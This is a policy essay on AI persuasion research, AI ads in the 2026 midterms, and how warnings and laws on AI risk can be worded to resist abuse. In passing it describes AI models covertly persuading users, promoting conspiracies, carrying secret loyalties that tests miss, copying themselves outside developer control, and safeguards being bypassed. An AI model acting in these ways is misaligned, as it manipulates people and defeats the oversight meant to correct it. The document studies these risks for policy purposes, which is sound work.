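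AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it wrote more. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, its lead vanished. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all the groups the number of claims closely tracked the amount of persuasion. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

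The effect extended to donations, at least small ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity increased it by just under 7 pence.

But when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on giving. A campaign using AI to persuade voters would therefore have to reach them shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

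Open conversation also changed people's opinions in other experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which a six-minute chat moved support for an American presidential candidate by nearly four points out of a hundred. Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about unfamiliar policies, since most already have an opinion of the candidates.

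The most relevant experiment on disinformation is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. But a later correction reversed the damage, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A malicious user can leave out the accuracy instruction, but a developer can build similar limits into the product without anyone policing what citizens post.

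### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments share a weakness, because the participants had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the secret manipulation that people fear. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot. The third group had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

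Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views normally differ. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

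Economic policy may not come up often when people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with email. If so, covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it, and a subject that came up every day might give a different result. The effect of the open conversation would probably fade too, judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' findings. This is still much better evidence about hidden persuasion than a fifteen-minute survey could provide.

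### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI on a much larger scale in the American midterm elections of November 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which was at most about $62,000. Total advertising spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated advertisements accounted for less than 3% of it.

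AI advertising still grew quickly during the campaign. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 AI advertisements and less than half the final spending total. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had helped make them.

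Javaid (2026) is headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat who was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results rule out a decisive advantage for whoever buys the most AI content, but not a small effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

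Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He reasons that effective AI messaging would have caused a late swing to the Republicans, which polls would have partly missed. But many of the advertisements had been running for weeks or months, so polls taken near the election would already have reflected most of any effect.

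His figures on campaign chatbots are more informative. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted by text message replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and at most 340 long exchanges. If an open conversation changed 21 answers in every hundred, as in the covert-persuasion experiment, those 340 exchanges would change about 70. The experiment and the election are therefore consistent, because few people want to argue with AI even though it can argue very well. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, and found that they judged the contact more harshly if it came from AI or set out to persuade them.

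Few voters asked chatbots for help either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that 8% of American adults had used one for information about the election. Chatbots' answers to practical questions about when, where and how to vote were right about 92–95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Even a 5% error rate is poor for questions such as when a deadline falls.

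Foreign governments kept trying to spread disinformation. In October OpenAI stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes this case and the Brennan Center's tests of popular chatbots, which consistently pushed back against election conspiracies. Most could not recognise AI-made pictures, audio or video, even their own. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, report that testers could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models. The supply of fakes is therefore hard to stop, but they may not reach many people. Tadepalli notes that none of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point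 scale of how far such operations spread.

### Reach and the owners of chatbots

A message's influence depends on how many people hear it as well as how well it persuades them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence, and the evidence supports him for outside campaigns and foreign spies. The company behind a popular chatbot can reach people more easily, because its users come back every day without being asked. Moving ten million of them by 1 percentage point would change 100,000 answers, far more than the texting campaign could. The covert-persuasion experiment doesn't show that such a small shift would last or affect a vote, but it suggests that the main concern should be actors who can direct a widely used model.

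A government could be that actor. China's testing standard already requires chatbots to give acceptable answers about politics. So "mass persuasion risk", one of the phrases Patel feared officials would stretch, is a real possibility. A law that let ministers supervise a chatbot's political answers could increase that risk, and a false-news law aimed at individual posts, such as Turkey's, does almost nothing to reduce it.

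Some responses need no new power over speech. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the conversation, which disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade and gave its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive across 60 British policy proposals, most of them chosen because AI had been persuasive about them before. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning also gave people some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose therefore seems to help more than just disclosing that it is AI. Covert operators would not show the card voluntarily, so a rule requiring it would work best on companies and campaigns that a regulator can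 identify.

### What alarming people does

Warnings about disinformation also have effects. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) report a US experiment that used two texts written to resemble ordinary journalism. One stressed the dangers of disinformation without qualification. The other said disinformation existed but explained the evidence that its reach and persuasive power were limited.

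Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the alarming text raised people's sense of the danger and, more importantly, increased support for heavily restrictive regulation of online speech. The balanced text lowered the sense of danger and did not increase that support. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their study is the most direct evidence available that the wording of a warning can help a government that wants to censor.

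The experiment also shows why campaigners who think the public is too relaxed about a threat may not want a balanced account, which could relax people further. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch answer that a balanced account can cover real dangers while putting them in the context of good evidence. That works well for election deepfakes, where the evidence turned out to be reassuring. For a danger such as loss of control over AI, an accurate account might still be frightening, and the experiment did not test the effect of such an account.

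Alarm about misinformation can also reduce trust in accurate information. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023), an experiment with 1,305 people, found that warnings about the threat of misinformation could make accurate news seem less credible. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos. A politician caught on a genuine recording would benefit from that scepticism.

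Critics also complain that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the critics' claim, but it doesn't show how such warnings affect support for security powers, because people who worry about both bias and extinction may either want or oppose more surveillance.

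### Fear, trust and civil liberties

Research on terrorism is closer to that question. For *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the more willing they were to trade civil liberties for security. But people who distrusted the government were less willing, whatever their level of fear. The survey can't prove that fear made people more willing to give up liberties, since people who favour strong policing may also be quicker to see threats.

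Experiments make it less likely that this explanation accounts for everything. For *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister gave some participants material about the threat of terrorism and others more cheerful material. Those reminded of the threat tended to become warier of outsiders and to care more about strong leadership. For *With Malice toward Some* (1995), George Marcus and colleagues varied what people read about fictional political groups. Readers were less willing to respect a group's rights when it seemed treacherous and belligerent, but its chance of gaining power made little difference.

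If the same is true of AI, naming an enemy may matter more than saying disaster is likely. A story about a race with China includes a treacherous rival, unlike a story about a laboratory accident. A warning that AI could let a few officials or executives seize power might reduce support for security powers, because it gives people a reason to distrust whoever would hold them. These are guesses, since hostility towards a political group may not resemble fear of a technology. Neither Jungherr and Rauchfleisch nor Hoes and Gilardi compared stories about a national race, human extinction and concentrated power.

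An experiment that did so should ask about particular measures instead of general concern, such as whether participants would let an intelligence agency inspect new models, a civilian regulator block one, or police search chatbot conversations. Extinction warnings might raise support for the regulator's power but not for the police search, which would reassure people who issue such warnings. If support for all three measures rose together, Patel's fear would look much better founded.

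### From a survey answer to a law

Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only what people say shortly after reading something. Most of AI's persuasive effect on policy attitudes disappeared within months, and the effect of one alarming article may fade too. But people who follow the news see such articles constantly, so an experiment with a single text may capture only a small part of the effect of years of alarm.

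Public opinion may also matter less than the opinions of a few officials. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records in secret, Pakistan's 2025 speech law followed a request from army commanders, and President Trump reportedly held back his AI order because one former adviser raised concerns. In each case, the few people whose opinions mattered had information or interests that ordinary survey participants lack.

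Voters can still make it easier or harder for a government to take a new power. If most people believe that false posts threaten the country, a minister who already wants a censorship law can pass it more easily, and the law will be harder to repeal. Researchers could learn more about how politicians respond by testing the same warnings on legislators and their staff. ControlAI's briefings of British politicians would have been a good opportunity if the group had randomly varied its message and recorded which powers each politician would then support.

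## How to word a warning and a law so that they are harder to abuse

Without an experiment on legislators, advice about wording has to rest mainly on how officials have used existing laws, which is more useful for drafting laws than warnings. A warning can influence which bills reach a legislature, but officials can freely ignore its careful phrasing. Ignoring a statute is riskier because someone can take them to court.

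### Writing the warning

A warning is hardest to abuse when it names a particular harm and explains how that harm would happen. A minister could cite "AI threatens national security" in support of almost any power, including one over newspapers. "AI could soon guide someone with no laboratory training through making a virus that kills thousands" would instead support tests of what models can do in biology and checks on customers who order custom DNA. A specific warning also gives outsiders something to examine, as Anthropic's list of software flaws did in April 2026.

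Campaigners who warn of one specific route to disaster lose credibility if it never happens. People who fear superintelligence also reasonably object that it might use a method no human has thought of, so requiring every warning to name a mechanism could rule out the worst case. Campaigners can partly address this by naming behaviour that would make many such methods possible, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

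Warnings should also count governments among the possible causes of catastrophe. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they need nobody's cooperation. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Senior officials could keep for themselves AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain enough power to stage a coup.

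Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. People who have been warned that someone could use AI to seize power are less likely to respond by giving one agency sole control of the strongest models. This warning is also compatible with the fear of losing control to AI. Someone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI systems they used, and would have removed many of the people who might notice if those systems had aims of their own.

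Ministers may not want to work with people whose warnings describe them as a threat. Some of the remedies also conflict with other safety measures, since sharing a model more widely gives spies more places to steal it from. A harder objection is that governments rarely pass laws against themselves, though legislators do sometimes try to restrain the executive. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

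Campaigners can also state which powers they are not asking for. A group that wants developers to test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities could add that this danger does not justify removing political posts or keeping files on protesters. If a minister later cited the group to support such a measure, journalists could quote that statement in response.

These disclaimers have to be honest. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that he favoured several imperfect defences against biological weapons, including monitoring how people use AI models and contacting the police quickly. A campaigner who agrees with Ball cannot honestly rule out all monitoring, and should explain what a company would look for and when it would call the police.

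Officials may still quote the frightening half of a statement and leave out the rest. A disclaimer is much more useful in a legal text than in an essay, where it binds nobody. Section 3(c) of Trump's June 2026 order, for example, prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. Campaigners who support a bill can ask for a similar clause listing the powers the bill does not grant.

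### California's definition and three test cases

Patel expects officials to make terms such as "catastrophic risk" mean whatever they want. California has put that term into law, so it is possible to check how far it would stretch. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which the state enacted that month. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A danger from such a model is a catastrophic risk only if it meets all of these conditions:

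- It is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

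The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

For comparison, suppose another law let officials act against any model that posed "a threat to national security", without defining the phrase. Such a law is plausible, since serious damage to national security was one ground for the shutdown power that Alex Sobel proposed in Britain.

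If a model told its users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, officials could not call this a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Criticising a policy is not one of the acts the law lists, and the law would not count the billions in stock market losses that officials might blame on the criticism. Officials would have a better chance under the undefined clause. American presidents have imposed tariffs on steel under a law meant to protect national security, so officials could describe the criticism as undermining a security measure. A court might disagree, but the developer would have to pay for the case and might find it cheaper to change the model's answers.

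A model that refuses to help with mass surveillance is a closer case. The acts listed in SB 53 include evading the control of a model's "developer or user", so a police agency using the model could claim that a refusal evaded its control. The agency would still have to connect the refusal with mass harm, perhaps by arguing that the model could have found a bomber who went on to kill 60 people. A judge would probably reject this, because controlling a system normally means being able to stop or correct it, not getting whatever one asks for. But the drafters could have ruled the argument out by stating in one more sentence that a model does not evade control by declining a request if its developer can still correct it or shut it down.

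Under the clause that leaves its terms undefined, the agency would hardly need to make an argument. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic's restrictions, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that complaint as it applied to the Pentagon's own systems.

SB 53 does much less about a model that helps with the surveillance. Surveillance does not normally kill 50 people in one incident, human officials would direct it, and the definition excludes lawful federal activity. A state has limited power to regulate the federal government anyway. A bloodless coup that people carried out with obedient AI would probably fall outside the definition too, even if it ended democracy permanently. So the wording protects a developer from some abuses of the law but does not cover the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

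The last case is a model that helps someone make and release a dangerous virus. SB 53 clearly covers this if the help is at an expert's level and the virus could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The law's exclusion for public information would apply to a model that only repeated a textbook, but not to one that worked out why the user's experiment had failed. A model that combines a hundred published papers into one plan is harder to classify, because the developer would argue that every fact was public and the state would argue that the plan was not.

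The undefined clause would avoid that dispute, but it could also cover a model that helps a vaccine laboratory study the same virus. The earlier virus case is the only one of the three in which the state clearly should act, and the narrow definition already covers it, so the undefined clause mostly adds power over the other two.

Campaigners who recommend SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk should quote it in full, because a careless paraphrase can broaden it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists mass casualties, help with weapons, unsupervised crime and evading control as alternatives. In the law itself, the last three count only if they could lead to mass harm. On the looser reading, a model that evaded its user's control would be a catastrophic risk even if nobody could get hurt, and an official annoyed by a refusal would want that reading.

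The Future of Privacy Forum also describes a stricter test in New York's proposed RAISE Act, under which the harm must be a "probable consequence" of what the developer does. This test would be even harder to abuse, but it would exclude some of the worst dangers. For example, a 5% chance of killing a million people is not probable, but most people would want a government to know about it.

### Disclosure before licences

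SB 53 also limits what the state can do about a catastrophic risk, because it relies on disclosure and gives the state no power to block a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. China's 2023 rules do not require this. All developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

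Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Such duties are preferable mainly because they give officials much less control over a company than a licence would. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, but supported SB 53. He told Wiblin that transparency and whistleblower protection would help in almost any future, whereas interest groups would capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs.

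*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a related argument through invented scenes. In one, a regulator repeatedly refuses computing power for a harmless safety experiment while approving requests from defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms. In another, a safety researcher has to fix a minor fault for the regulator instead of investigating a capability that worries her. The scenes illustrate a real danger that a licensing agency will drift from its original purpose, but they are not evidence of it.

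Disclosure is a good first step, but it is weak as a last defence because a company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to pay it. Whatever the penalty, a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Secrecy can weaken the act further. A developer may remove material from its published documents to protect national security, although it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. These exceptions have legitimate uses, but together they could hide the military and intelligence work that people who fear an AI-enabled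 coup would most want to know about. A legislature could let an independent inspector read the removed passages and challenge any removal that only prevents embarrassment.

Audits face a more practical objection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that the outside audits and tests for severe risks in one proposed federal framework relied on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan, but not whether the plan was good enough. Licensing has the same problem, because a licensing agency would need the same tests to decide which models to approve.

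Evaluators should also be independent of the security agencies, which can classify results that the public ought to see. An agency can still answer a narrow technical question and leave the judgment of the model to a civilian body, as with the nuclear tests of Claude.

The best objection to this arrangement is that evaluators who are independent of the security agencies may still depend on the companies they evaluate. Under a bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the fees itself and assigning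 an evaluator to each company.

### Powers with an end date

A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider a power after the fear that produced it has faded. This takes time, and a useful safeguard may lapse because they are arguing about something else. Sceptics object that legislators nearly always renew the power. France and the United States have both tested this objection recently.

In May 2023 France authorised an experiment for the 2024 Olympics in which software analysed video from cameras and drones to detect things such as an abandoned bag or a crowd surge. The law did not allow facial recognition. It covered sporting, recreational and cultural events, and the experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025.

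A review by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to continue the experiment. Parliament then added an extension to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no connection, even indirect, with the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts. By then the original end date had passed, so the power had lapsed.

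The extension soon returned in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, supported it while acknowledging it would end before those Games began. In December 2025, Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) tried to delete it in *Amendement N° CL7*. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues proposed in *Amendement N° CL44* to limit the experiment to the Games, from 1 to 17 February 2030. Both amendments failed, and the new end date was 31 December 2027.

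The government did not wait for that date either, and in 2026 it proposed a public order bill. In May, the Sénat (2026) listed one of the bill's articles as extending and widening the experiment. A government amendment in the Assemblée nationale would move the end date to 31 December 2030, so an experiment planned for less than two years would last more than seven. The amendment's supporters said it would leave the system's purposes unchanged. Green members replied that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked. The bill reached its final debate in the Assemblée nationale (2026) on 21 July.

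The French sunset clause forced ministers to return to parliament, and for a while it ended the power. But it had no rule for an inconclusive result, so weak evidence became a reason to extend the power. Legislators could fix this by specifying in advance how well a system must perform, who will measure it, and that the power ends if the results are unclear. They could also require a separate bill for each renewal. The French extensions appeared in bills on transport, the Winter Olympics and public order, and few members would vote on those bills mainly because of the cameras.

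An expiry date can give supporters of a power a chance to expand it. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners overseas without a warrant for each person. The agencies also obtain messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them. When the law came up for renewal in 2024, an attempt in the House of Representatives to require a warrant for such searches failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The renewal also widened the range of companies that must assist with the surveillance, according to Proton, a company that sells privacy software.

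In 2026 it helped the opponents more. In April the House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress passed a short extension to 30 April (Michigan Public, 2026). On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill included concessions, such as tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a requirement that the FBI explain in writing its searches for information about Americans (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The two chambers could not agree, so they extended the law again, to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

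Then Congress missed the renewal deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, according to States Newsroom's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (2026). The lapse changed less than it seemed to, because the secret surveillance court had already certified the programme until March 2027, and that approval remained valid after the statute expired. Collection could therefore continue for about nine months without a renewed law, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

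A well-drafted sunset clause would end the orders issued under a law soon after the law itself expires. The drawback for AI is that an order keeping a dangerous model off the market would also end if Congress deadlocked over renewing the law. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting end dates on intrusive powers, such as inspecting a company's systems, and letting a judge keep an individual safety order in force. Duties to report accidents need a sunset clause much less, since officials can do little harm with them.

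### Anthropic's draft bill

Court review, the other common protection, requires the government to give its reasons to someone it does not control, but it is slow, and judges know little about AI models. Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it is to write this protection without making the power useless.

In the framework that accompanied Amodei's June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with California's definition, for developers above certain thresholds for computing power and for either revenue or research spending. It then circulated a bill based on those ideas to members of Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.

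Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Stanciuc's summary, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the bill refers only to the developer's control, that wording prevents the argument that a model has escaped control when it refuses a user's request. The Commerce Department would have to take its case to federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

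*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is a serious fault, because a judge who must consider only one side's losses will tend to favour that side.

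Hashim considers the draft worse overall than the FRONTIER Act, which one member of Congress from each party introduced in July. Under the draft, Anthropic's evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what makes a model safe. The draft would also override several state AI laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is now. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

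Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". He agreed that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does, and promised to rewrite the passage on state laws. Anthropic has an interest in limiting a power that the government could use against it. It has also recently experienced abuse of government power, since a federal judge found that officials had punished it for its speech.

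Cimino's defence relies partly on a comparison with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

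That law limits such an order to five days, which suggests a compromise. A judge could halt a model within hours on specified evidence, then hear both sides before the order expired. At the hearing, the government would have to prove its case, and the judge would weigh the harm of wrongly halting the model against the harm of wrongly allowing it. A five-day halt would hurt a developer, but it would give an official far less leverage than an indefinite ban. The judge could demand more evidence for a second order, so that officials could not keep a model off the market with a series of temporary ones.

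The amount of evidence needed could also depend on whether a release is reversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded. Waiting for proof of imminent danger is therefore more reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers than for one whose weights can be downloaded.

A law's safeguards will not restrain officials who can use a different law. Mowshowitz observes that the government has already blocked models in an improvised way. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic took two models, Mythos and Fable 5, offline for everyone after the administration sent it an export-control directive. Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, officials who expected to lose in court could still try those powers instead. To prevent this, a new law needs to state that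 its procedure is the only way to block a model on safety grounds.

### A power to halt AI work

Even a fast procedure for blocking one model might not be enough. A dangerous system could emerge during training, before anyone tries to release it, or several companies could race ahead because each is afraid to stop alone. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test inside OpenAI. After that and several other incidents, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. People who expect a crisis to unfold in days conclude that governments need a general power to halt AI work, which a rule about a particular model doesn't provide.

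Critics see such a power as the most dangerous of all. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* criticises a plan by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that includes building shutdown switches into hardware, tracking chips and moving computing into centralised data centres. It warns that the plan may do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent, and prefers open research, insurance, competing private certifiers and voluntary standards. But it concedes that central control would work faster in an acute crisis, and none of its alternatives could stop a company that refused to take part.

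In a more moderate argument, Ball told Wiblin that making sure nobody could build a dangerous open-source model would require "massive government intrusion into private life". He would accept that some people will get past the safeguards, and rely on intelligence work, DNA screening and disease surveillance to limit the damage. This is sensible for most biological threats, because a society can survive an outbreak and improve its defences. It is less convincing for a system that could permanently escape human control, because society might not get a chance to recover.

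A legislature could write a halting power in advance and keep it fairly narrow. The law could list the events that allow a halt, such as a model running copies of itself outside its developer's control. It could cover only large training runs and experiments with the most capable models at named data centres, and exclude home computers and anything people publish. Any halt could end after two weeks unless both a court and the legislature agreed to extend it.

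Even a carefully worded law would leave two risks. A president could exaggerate an incident and shut down the country's AI companies in the two weeks before an election, when many voters might be relying on chatbots for information. And after a real emergency, frightened legislators could renew a shutdown for years, as they have renewed other powers. Careful wording can make both abuses slower and more visible, but it cannot prevent them if the courts and the legislature allow them.

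Leaving the power out of the law is also risky, because a government facing a fast-moving danger will probably use whatever older law it can find. The export-control directive to Anthropic shows how easily that can happen. How much power lawmakers should grant in advance depends largely on how much warning they expect. If a dangerous system would take months to become uncontrollable, officials have time to persuade a judge before they act. A short halt followed by a hearing is safer if it would take only days, and the law's conditions for ending the halt then matter more than those for starting it.
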